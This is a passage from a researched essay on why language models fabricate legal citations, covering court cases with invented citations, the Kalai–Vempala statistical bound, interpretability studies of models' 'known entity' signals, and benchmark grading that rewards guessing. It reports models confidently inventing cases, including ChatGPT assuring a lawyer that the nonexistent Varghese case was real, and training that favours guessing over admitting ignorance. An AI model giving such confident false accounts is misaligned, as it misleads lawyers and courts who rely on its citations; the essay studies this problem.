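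But ChatGPT got the citation for *Tseng* right, so its recall can evidently differ between two cases from the same court on much the same subject.

*Schlichter v. Kennedy*, a California appeal, involved four real case names with wrong citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors"* reprints part of the opinion. The lawyer blamed clerical error. Justice Frank Menetrez rejected that explanation because all four citations were completely different from the correct ones, not just missing a few digits or showing extra or swapped ones. He concluded that they had the hallmarks of generative AI. The lawyer had admitted using AI for one of the two documents, and told The Volokh Conspiracy that the cases were real and that AI might have caused the wrong citations. The court therefore only inferred that a model wrote them, though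 the inference is reasonable.

If a model did write them, it may have recalled the names and guessed the numbers, as GPT-4.1 often did with academic papers. Or it may have invented four believable names that happened to belong to real cases, which is easy with common names such as *United States v. Lopez*. The court also found that the real cases didn't support the points for which the lawyer had cited them. Either coincidence or a memory of the names without the rulings would explain that well. For *Zicherman*, coincidence is much less likely, because the name is unusual and the real case does concern an airline's liability.

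### Statutes as a contrast

If scarcity in the training text is a main cause of invented references, models should invent fewer references to law that people repeat more often. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) partly tests this with Thai statutes. The study gave 33 models questions from decided Thai cases and checked the statute sections in their answers against a database of 106,041 sections from 5,912 laws. In one setting, the models had no documents or search tool.

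From memory alone, the best models invented almost no sections. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157, all of which exist. Together with Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Gemini 4, it cited 23,273, of which nine do not exist. By contrast, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a proprietary model with extra legal training, invented 11.1% of its sections, and the worst open-weight model (one that anyone can download) invented 53.0%. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none.

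Thai statutes contain about one section for every 63 American decisions in Harvard's collection. Courts also cite the same sections repeatedly. The 1,670 cases in the full benchmark contain 9,223 citations to 3,006 sections, or about three per section. This fits the idea that repetition keeps models from inventing citations, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues did not measure how often any section appears in training text.

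Statute numbering offers another explanation. Sections generally run in sequence from 1 to the end of a law, so a model that remembers the name of a long code can guess a number and usually cite a real section. A guessed page in the Federal Reporter is the first page of a decision only about one time in ten, and hardly ever the first page of the right one. Consistent with this, 82% of the 19,815 invented references named a law that does not exist, and only 18% cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

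A model can name a section that exists but is wrong for the case. The researchers compared the sections each model named with those the court had relied on, scoring a perfect match as 1 and no overlap as 0. Without documents, the proprietary models scored between 0.12 and 0.60. Not every difference is a mistake, since some of the extra sections may have been relevant law that the court didn't need. Still, the best models were much better at naming sections that exist than at naming the ones that decided the case.

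The Thai results show that a model can cite law from memory at length with almost no inventions, but not that the same models could do this for millions of American decisions, most of which few people cite. Extra training on legal text also didn't reliably supply the missing knowledge. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal invented somewhat fewer sections than its base model (11.1% against 14.9%), but its answers from memory scored slightly lower.

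## The statistical argument that a well-trained base model must fabricate

Kalai and Vempala argue that enough storage to retain the details of every case would not, by itself, stop a model from inventing citations. Their theorem applies even to a base model that has memorized every fact in an error-free training text. If the model's probabilities match the frequencies of ordinary text, it will still generate falsehoods, at a rate that depends on how many facts appear in the training text exactly once.

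### How much the training text leaves out

In statistics, the missing mass is the probability that a new citation refers to a case the training text never cites. Nobody can measure it directly, because it concerns text outside the sample. Alan Turing devised an estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the number of items that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the size of the sample. For facts in training data, this is called the singleton rate.

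If 15 of the 100 citations in a pile of briefs are to cases cited nowhere else in the pile, then a citation removed at random has a 15% chance of being to a case that doesn't appear among the other 99. The next citation from the same kind of brief should therefore be to a new case about 15% of the time. An estimate from 100 citations is rough, but one from 100 million is almost certainly within 0.1 percentage points of the true value, however unevenly lawyers cite cases.

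### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala then make some assumptions about the text and the model:

- Each training document contains at most one fact, and the documents are independent samples from one unchanging source.
- The training text contains no falsehoods.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- The facts are arbitrary, so all the statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. (They call this regularity.)
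- The model is calibrated. Among statements that it generates with a given probability, that probability matches their average frequency in the source.

A calibrated model has to give statements outside the training text roughly the total probability that they have in the source, which is the missing mass. It has no way to tell which of these statements are true, and nearly all of them are false. Most of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability,

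false statements ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here "false statements" means the share of the model's output that is false, and n is the number of training documents. With 100 million documents and 640,000 false citations for every true one, the last two terms add up to about 0.001. Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts appeared only once in the training data, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described.

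### Writing a citation and recognizing one

In this version of the theorem, the model writes without a prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the theorem to questions and to the answer "I don't know" by comparing generating text with judging it.

Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the source and half are false ones, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. The task is to say which are valid. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Nobody needs to run the test, which is only a device for the proof. The result is

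err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, err_iiv is the share of test items that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), and |V| is the number of valid strings. The last symbol, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the strings it accepts and the total probability of the same strings in the source.

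The judge can err by accepting a false string. The model gives each such string a probability above 1/|E|, but the string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model therefore generates these falsehoods at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

The judge can also reject true strings. Say these strings make up 15% of the source and so 7.5% of the test. A calibrated model also gives about 15% of its probability to strings below the threshold. True strings can take up only a little of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 15%, which is again twice the judge's error, must therefore go to false strings. Adding the two cases gives the formula.

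Now suppose the questions ask for the reporter citations of named cases. A model with perfect memory can judge every citation that appeared in its training text. The training text contains no information about the citations of the other cases, so the proof can treat those citations as if they were drawn at random after training ended. On average, no judge can do better than a coin toss on them. If 15% of the questions are about such cases, the judge gets 7.5% of the test wrong, and doubling this gives 15% again.

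### The singleton bound, with numbers

The resulting bound for arbitrary facts also holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| sr | Singleton rate: questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N | 0.15 |
| N | Number of training examples | 100 million |
| K | Smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question | 640,000 |
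| δ | Miscalibration | 0 |
| err | Probability of a false answer to a question from the same source | at least 0.135 |

The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the sampling term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. The term 2/K is only 0.000003. Subtracting both from 0.15 leaves 0.135, so a calibrated base model gives a false answer to at least about 13.5% of such questions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also describes a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its training data and guesses at random on other questions. In this example, that model would err at most 15.1% of the time. The lowest possible error rate for a calibrated model is therefore close to the singleton rate, and a better proof could not raise the lower bound much.

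The cases that appear once in the training data only help to estimate how many questions will be about cases that don't appear at all. The model doesn't necessarily err on the cases that appear once, because it could have memorized all of them.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

A badly calibrated model can fall below the bound. If it replied "I don't know" to every question, it would never state a falsehood, but it would give that reply a far higher probability than the reply has in the training text.

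Pretraining discourages this mismatch. Suppose the strings above the threshold make up 85% of the source, but the model gives them a total probability of only 80%. Raising all their probabilities slightly would lower the average next-token prediction penalty, so training can still improve the model. δ equals the rate at which the penalty changes under this adjustment, so it should be close to zero after training in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment.

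The direct evidence is more limited. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The chart covers multiple-choice questions with four options, a very different task from generating whole citations. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their own kind of calibration is impractical to measure for many models.

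A low penalty alone doesn't force a model to fabricate, either. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary model. It states falsehoods less than 1% of the time, and its penalty rises by at most 4.6 per document, a small increase for a long document. But real documents almost never consist only of "yay", so the model is badly calibrated, and further training would make it write "yay" less often.

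### Whether page numbers are arbitrary

Reporter citations fit the theorem better than most facts do. The theorem assumes that each answer can be written in only one way, and the standard citation format comes close to meeting that assumption. There is also no rule for working out from the name *Mager v. Wisconsin Central Ltd.* and the year 2019 that the decision starts on page 831. A decision usually starts about where the previous one ends, so a model could work out the page only if it had retained the order and length of everything before it in the volume.

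Context narrows the possibilities but doesn't identify the right one. A model that has learned the order of the courts still has about 7,000 candidates for a Sixth Circuit decision from 2019, and setting K to 7,000 barely changes the 13.5% floor. If the user supplied the volume, leaving only 200 pages to choose from, the floor would still be about 12.5%. The bound doesn't apply to parts of a citation that follow rules, such as the link between "U.S." and the Supreme Court.

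Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the regularity assumption because, if all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, a model could almost never make a discovery, meaning a true statement that is absent from its training text. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that are more likely to be true, each with a probability between α and β. When a model generates statements from the frontier, the expected ratio of true to false ones lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every frontier statement had an even chance of being true, the model would make, on average, one discovery for each falsehood.

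Their experiments support the idea that singletons help discovery. Models trained on data with more singletons correctly predicted more new materials and DNA changes. The experiments counted correct predictions, though, so they don't measure the rate of false ones.

The objection matters little for page numbers. If even the best candidates each have a 1 in 200 chance of being right, the model still writes 199 wrong page numbers for every right one, on average. The objection matters more for case names, because an invented name as common as *United States v. Lopez* will often match a real case by chance.

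### How often a case appears

The assumed singleton rate of 0.15 is too high for case citations. At that rate, a set of 100 million citations would include 15 million cases that appear only once, but Harvard's collection has only 6.7 million decisions in total, so the rate for a set that size can be at most 6.7%.

A more realistic figure is probably lower still. At ten citations per decision, as in the earlier illustration, there are 67 million citations in total. If a third of all decisions appear exactly once, the singleton rate is 3.3%. Subtracting the sampling term of about 1.7% leaves a floor of 1.6%. The one-third share is a guess, but the true floor can't be large if the average decision has many citations.

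Because references to articles tend to be repeated, Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical need for a model to invent them, except perhaps for articles published within the last day. Their reasoning applies only partly to court decisions. Authors advertise their articles, but nobody has much reason to publicize a routine district court ruling, and a new decision may not be cited for months.

The number of singletons also depends on how citations are counted. The theorem assumes independent examples, but an opinion may cite the same case a dozen times. Counting a case only once per opinion would be closer to that assumption, and would turn many cases that seem repeated into singletons. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, presumably including copies of the same opinion from different websites.

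Even so, a floor of a few percent is far below the error rates Dahl and colleagues found in their experiment, where GPT-3.5 gave wrong citations for 92% of appeals court cases. They chose cases at random, whereas the theorem assumes that questions are drawn as often as they come up in the source. This explains part of the difference but can hardly account for a 92% error rate. If a fifth of all decisions had no citation in the training text, a randomly chosen case would be one of them 20% of the time, while the next citation in a brief might be to one only 3% of the time.

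### What lawyers actually ask for

The singleton bound requires a question to have one right answer, as "What is the citation of *Mager*?" does. A request such as "Find a case holding that bankruptcy tolls the time limit" could have many right answers, or none.

The general inequality allows for many right answers. With prompts, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of false ones. If 1,000 decisions supported a point and a million false citations were available, the ratio would be 0.001. The coin-toss part of the argument fails, however, because a model can answer a question that never appeared in its training text by citing a case it has memorized instead of guessing.

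Kalai and Vempala's original version, without prompts, fits this kind of request more closely. Lawyers cite obscure cases as well as famous ones, and a calibrated model reproduces that variety. If 3% of lawyers' citations for a certain kind of point are to cases outside the training text, about 3% of the model's citations will also be to cases it has never encountered, which it will have to invent. It could avoid this by always citing the best-known case on the point, but then it would no longer be calibrated.

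Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests counting a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. If each citation had a 1.6% chance of being false, independently of the others, a brief with ten citations would have about a 15% chance of containing at least one false citation.

The theorem also assumes that users' questions come from the same source as the training examples. The paper calls this unrealistic and says errors may be more frequent when the assumption fails. Lawyers' requests probably do differ from ordinary legal text, because a lawyer has little reason to ask for a case she can already cite and is more likely to ask about obscure or unsettled points. Prompts can also reduce errors, for instance when the lawyer pastes in the opinion and the model can copy the facts from it.

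Real training text contains false citations too. Judge Castel's decision in *Mata v. Avianca* discusses *Varghese* at length, and a model could learn that citation from it. Such errors would add to those covered by the bound.

### Experimental tests

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theorem on models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements from the film database IMDb. Each statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some statements more than others. The share of false statements in the models' output rose almost linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0% to 50%.

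At the top of that range, the share of false statements was only half the singleton rate. The bound permits this if the model is poorly calibrated, and miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. The exact relationship varied between types of model, so Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on invented biographies. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer falsehoods. They then deliberately worsened calibration by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. This reduced the rate of false statements in T5-Small by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to ChatGPT's, the same repetition increased false statements, but repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8–10%.

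The 40% figure measures what the model wrote freely. The repeated biographies made up roughly a third of the later training text, so the model may have written about those people more often, a bias that Miao and Kearns warn about. When they asked T5-Small for a particular person's details, it was about as accurate as before. A lawyer who wants the citation of a named case is also asking for particular details, and would gain little from a model that writes about other cases more often.

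Poor calibration does not necessarily prevent fabrication either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumptions about sparse and arbitrary facts but drop the assumption of calibration. They prove that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training text almost certainly gives some to false ones. With high probability, nearly all the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. For case citations, a pairing of name and number that never appeared in the training text is very likely wrong, whether the right number was missing from that text or the model failed to retain it.

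Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework defines truth as whatever the source contains, so a lawyer's typing error in a citation would count as a fact. In their main experiment, they trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, and human and AI judges decided whether each new output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed closely followed the share that were new. But sounding like a review is a much lower standard than being true, and they say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

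### Errors that the bound doesn't explain

The bound gives a good reason to expect some invented citations from any calibrated base model, because no training text will include every case that lawyers cite. The minimum rate is probably a few percent or less, and it comes entirely from cases missing from the training text. The bound can't explain why GPT-4.1 garbled references to famous papers, or why ChatGPT misplaced *Zicherman*.

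Limited capacity, the other cause Kalai and Vempala suggest, could explain such errors, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* expresses the idea mathematically. It replaces err_iiv with the lowest misjudgment rate that any setting of the model's weights could achieve. If the weights can't hold all the citations, this rate stays above zero however often the citations appear. The paper gives a worked example for a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can't choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. Given equal numbers of sentences beginning "She" and "He", it is wrong at least half the time. There is no such calculation for a large model and court citations.

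The remedies differ too. As Kalai and Vempala point out, a database built only from the training text could correct errors of capacity, because that text contains the right citation. For a case missing from the training text, the model would need an outside source such as Westlaw.

The bound also no longer implies that the model must fabricate once post-training changes its calibration. In the worked example, an assistant could answer the 85% of questions covered in its training text and say "I don't know" to the other 15%. It would never fabricate a citation, and its δ would be 0.15, which reduces the floor to zero.

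## Whether a model can tell a remembered case from an invented one

An assistant could avoid fabrication by answering only the questions that its training text covers, but it would need a way to identify them. A model can lack a fact without having an internal signal that the fact is missing, and it can have that signal without acting on it. ChatGPT's weights held no facts about *Varghese*, because no such decision existed. Its internal calculations may still have differed measurably from those for a real case, and any such difference would be a signal. But the signal could prevent a false citation only if it made words such as "I can find no such case" more probable. The false citation alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT had no signal or had one that didn't affect its answer.

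### Asking the same question several times

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, looked for a way to detect invented references using only the models' own answers. They asked six models for five titles each on 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if the Bing search engine found no match. Four computer scientists checked 100 of these labels by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its 1,000 titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, GPT-3 73.6%, and three sizes of Llama 2 between 66.2% and 76.7%.

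The researchers then questioned each model about the titles it had generated. In the direct test, they asked ten times whether a title exists and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. In the indirect test, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote the work, then had the same model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. The indirect test comes from police work, where detectives interview witnesses separately and compare the details. When asked who wrote "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", for example, a model named three authors in one session and two entirely different ones in another.

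The researchers measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real title higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On GPT-4, asking the model for a title's authors gave an AUC of 0.878, and the simplest direct question about whether the title exists gave 0.887. On ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking for the authors worked better than asking directly. Combining both kinds of question worked best on every model, but no method did well on GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models.

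A check with an AUC of 0.88 could catch roughly 80% of false citations while wrongly flagging roughly 20% of real ones. In the Princeton experiment, 6.57% of GPT-5.1's case citations were false, or about 66 in 1,000. Such a check would flag about 53 of those 66, along with about 187 real citations, so nearly four in five of its warnings would be mistaken. Of the 760 citations it didn't flag, about 13 would be false, or 1.7%.

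Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hallucination is not entirely a training problem, since many of a model's inventions can be detected from its own answers. Their results at least partly support this for GPT-4. The weaker results for the smaller models could mean either that those models had less information about what they had invented or that their answers reflected less of it.

Later researchers have compared the meaning of repeated answers instead of lists of names. To calculate semantic entropy, they group answers that mean the same thing and compute −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Five matching answers give 0, and five different ones give 1.61. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of four Polish language models, applied this method to five answers per question and distinguished famous athletes from made-up ones with an AUC between 0.71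 and 0.83, depending on the model.

### Questioning a model about an invented case

A lawyer could run the same check on *Varghese* by asking in several new conversations who wrote the opinion or what happened to the passenger. The conversations need to be new because earlier answers can influence later ones, as they may have done when Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

Suppose the model picks a judge at random from twelve on the court. Three answers then all agree with a probability of 12 × (1/12)³, or 1 in 144. If it gives one judge a probability of 70%, they agree at least 34% of the time (0.7³). Models can have such favourites, as Llama 2 did with Justice Story. The choice of question therefore matters:

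| Question | Why answers about an invented case might agree | Why answers about a real case might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the opinion? | The model favours one judge of that court | It retained the ruling but not the author |
| Where was the passenger flying? | The airline's name suggests a Chinese city | Later opinions rarely repeat such details |
| What was the docket number? | Chance agreement is very unlikely | Few texts repeat the number |

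Agrawal and colleagues found that GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. An invented case that blends several real ones could produce equally consistent answers. They also found instances where a model produced a real title but couldn't name its authors, and similar failures may be common with obscure decisions. The consistency of a model's answers therefore can't prove whether a case is real. Dahl and colleagues also found that the models they tested were poor at judging their own legal answers.

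### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Repeated questioning shows only what a model writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model from "features", units that often become active for a recognizable concept, such as a sport or a person. They traced which features increased or reduced the activity of others, then tested these findings by changing those features in the original model.

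They asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, and by the basketball star Michael Jordan. The circuit they describe works like this:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features. These make an apology the likely start of the reply, whatever the question.
2. A personal name activates "unknown name" features, which add to the activity of the "can't answer" features.
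3. If the name is familiar, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
4. Features related to sport meanwhile make the name of a sport more likely. For Batkin the apology outweighs them. For Jordan it does not, and the model answers "Basketball".

When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, it sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". The default refusal appears to come from post-training. Without the conversation format, the model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

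The researchers found a natural error of this kind when they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers and less widely known, it said it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate some of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, even though the model couldn't supply one of his papers. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

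Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and other changes worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity. The researchers also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes.

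Work on other models supports the general idea. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types of entity, some internal features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones.

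The researchers then strengthened an "unknown" feature while the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown entities of each type, and the model refused nearly all of them. Removing that feature's influence from the weights greatly reduced refusals, and strengthening a "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The researchers had found these features in the base model, but the features also affected refusals in the chat model, which suggests that post-training used a signal the base model already had. The "unknown" feature also weakened the part of the model that retrieves facts about a name.

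They also asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew a particular entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, although its internal features differed between known and unknown ones. Something similar may have happened when ChatGPT assured Schwartz that *Varghese* was real, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine that model's features.

### Whether a case name can seem familiar by mistake

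"Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" contains the name of a widely known airline. If that name activates "known" features, it could suppress a refusal even though the model has no information about the case, much as Karpathy's name did. This is an inference from experiments with questions about athletes and researchers, and ChatGPT in early 2023 may not have had a comparable circuit.

Schwartz's first requests for cases did not mention *Varghese*, so the name can't explain why ChatGPT started to answer. The subject might explain it, since air travel and bankruptcy are both familiar legal topics. The name could have mattered later, when Schwartz asked whether the case was real.

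In examples from Ferrando and colleagues, familiar words did not make invented names pass as known. Their "unknown" feature became active for the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", both of which closely resemble famous titles. A few examples can't show how often this happens, though, and one changed word in a famous title may be easier to detect than a new pairing of two ordinary litigants.

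Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They tested the smaller Gemma 2 model on 30 questions about obviously invented names, such as the capital of "Karvistan", and 30 about plausible inventions, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora". It refused 40% of the first set and only 13% of the second. The plausible questions often used dates, numbers or institutions, so the two sets differed in more than how familiar the names were, but the plausible questions are still closer to an invented court case.

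*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal state mainly shows whether it is drawing on stored associations, not whether the result is true. A false answer built from strong associations then looks much like genuine recall, which might be why plausible inventions escape detection. For example, legal text strongly associates airlines with passengers' injury claims, so an invented suit by a passenger against an airline might look much like a remembered one.

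Common case names create a related risk. *United States v. Lopez* is a famous 1995 Supreme Court decision, but many other defendants have the same surname. A model that recognizes the name could try to answer a question about a different Lopez case that it doesn't know.

### When a signal does not change the answer

Two studies from 2026 found clear signals in models that still made up many answers. Galeone and colleagues used 100 questions, half of them about invented names, to train a simple classifier on the internal state of the smaller Gemma 2 model. The classifier separated the real names from the invented ones perfectly. Yet when the model was asked another 100 questions, all about invented names, it fabricated answers to about 70% of them. Half the names in this second set were plausible, while the invented names in the classifier's set were all obvious. The classifier may therefore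 have relied partly on spelling, and may not have done as well on plausible names like "Treaty of Valmora".

They then compared the direction in the model's internal states that best indicated an invented name with the direction that made refusals more likely. The two were about 83° apart, so a strong signal along one has little effect along the other. Adding a combination of the two directions to the model's internal states raised refusals of the plausible inventions from 13% to 60%, and caused one mistaken refusal in 55 real questions. But a small Llama 3.2 model had nearly the same angle and refused every invented name, so the angle can't by itself explain the difference in behaviour.

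The Polish study found an even wider gap between the models' internal activity and their answers. It used famous, obscure and made-up athletes, cities, writers and musicians, 42 of each kind, and measured the models' internal activity before they wrote anything. That activity distinguished famous names from made-up ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or nonexistent people, the models refused twice and hedged once.

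Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, disputes that refusal is the usual default. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, refused 147 of 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after its training data ended. On older questions it gave 156 wrong answers and never refused. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and that a recent date seems to trigger refusal. If so, the default refusal seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one possible result of post-training rather than how all assistants work.

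Kazei also changed Qwen's internal state just before it answered, to make a refusal more likely. At the highest strength, all 30 replies that had been wrong now opened with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% of them became refusals, because the model usually went on to answer anyway. The opposite change turned most refusals into wrong answers and very few into correct ones, so making Qwen more likely to answer did not uncover facts that its refusals had hidden. Most answers that were already correct stayed correct after this change.

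All these models have at most 11 billion weights, apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. The results may not hold for the largest current models.

### Rare cases and partial memory

A signal that separates famous names from invented ones may be of little use for court decisions, because most are real but not famous. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities that fell between known and unknown, a group that would include many decisions. Recognizing the name *Mager*, for example, doesn't establish whether 831 is the right page.

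Evidence on this harder task is much weaker. When the smallest first-generation Gemma model answered instead of refusing, Ferrando and colleagues' best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.73. In the Polish study, a classifier reached 0.93 for famous athletes on the largest model, but results were inconsistent across models. Even the largest model got every detail right for only 19 of the 42 athletes. On obscure questions, Kazei found that Qwen's internal state predicted correct answers no better than the wording of the question did. A repeat of the test on balanced samples showed small gains that could have been due to chance.

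*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) suggests that the timing of the check matters too. Signs of a true answer depend mainly on information from the question when the subject is popular, but more often come from the answer the model has already written when it is obscure. A check made before the model writes a citation could therefore miss some evidence. Semantic entropy, which uses finished answers, separated right from wrong answers about famous athletes with an AUC of up to 0.87.

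A model can still benefit from a familiarity signal without judging every page number. In the Polish study, real but obscure names differed from famous ones almost as clearly as made-up names did, with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. An assistant could use such a signal to avoid citing unfamiliar cases from memory. It would withhold some correct citations to obscure cases along with invented ones, but a lawyer would have to look up both anyway. This would not have prevented the error in *Zicherman* if ChatGPT recognized the case name and only failed to recall the numbers.

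The signal for correct answers is also much stronger in some models than in others. On PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure subjects, Kazei found that the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B predicted correct answers 24.9 percentage points better than the wording of the question alone. The gain was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the difference.

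Post-training may explain the difference between the models. Meta trained Llama 3 on refusals generated for questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly. Google also trained Gemma 2 on refusals, as Ferrando and colleagues note, so the important step may be choosing questions that the particular model gets wrong. Kazei compared finished models instead of training one model in both ways, so other differences between them could be responsible.

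## Why training favours an answer over an admission of ignorance

A model that has no memory of a case can still avoid a false citation by saying so. Whether it does depends largely on post-training, and therefore on which answers developers reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* opens with an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who was one of them, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model evidently had no firm memory of the date but guessed anyway. The paper attributes this to developers judging models by tests that reward guessing.

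### Binary grading

Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a test includes a question about the first page of *Mager*. A model that declines to answer scores zero, while a model that names a page has an expected score equal to the probability that the page is right. That probability may be tiny, but the volume has a limited number of pages and one of them is correct, so at least one page has a probability above zero. Naming that page has a better expected score than declining.

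Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however little the model remembers. If a faint memory gives it 20% confidence in a page number, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even with no memory of *Mager*, a guess has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of being right, so its average score is still above 0.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that each test question state a confidence threshold, t, and that graders subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

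p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying this by 1 − t leaves p − t, so answering pays only if the model's confidence is above the stated threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 20% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

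At a threshold of 0.75, the 20% guess loses 2.2 points on average, since 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. (The paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make it worth guessing at anything above 67% confidence.)

Exams for people have long penalised wrong answers, as in India's engineering and medical entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to print the threshold in the question. One model could then do well at every threshold by answering more freely when the threshold is low. Otherwise, a developer has to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model suited to one threshold will do badly at another.

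The proof assumes that some answer other than an abstention would earn the point. This is true of a question about the first page of *Mager*, but it may not be true of what Schwartz asked. If no court had accepted his theory of tolling, any citation would have scored zero, the same as an abstention. A test could give a point for answering "no court has held this" to such a question. But a model trained only on questions whose answer is a citation would never earn a point by reporting that none exists.

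### What the tests reward

The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common binary grading is. They took eight from two public leaderboards and added SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

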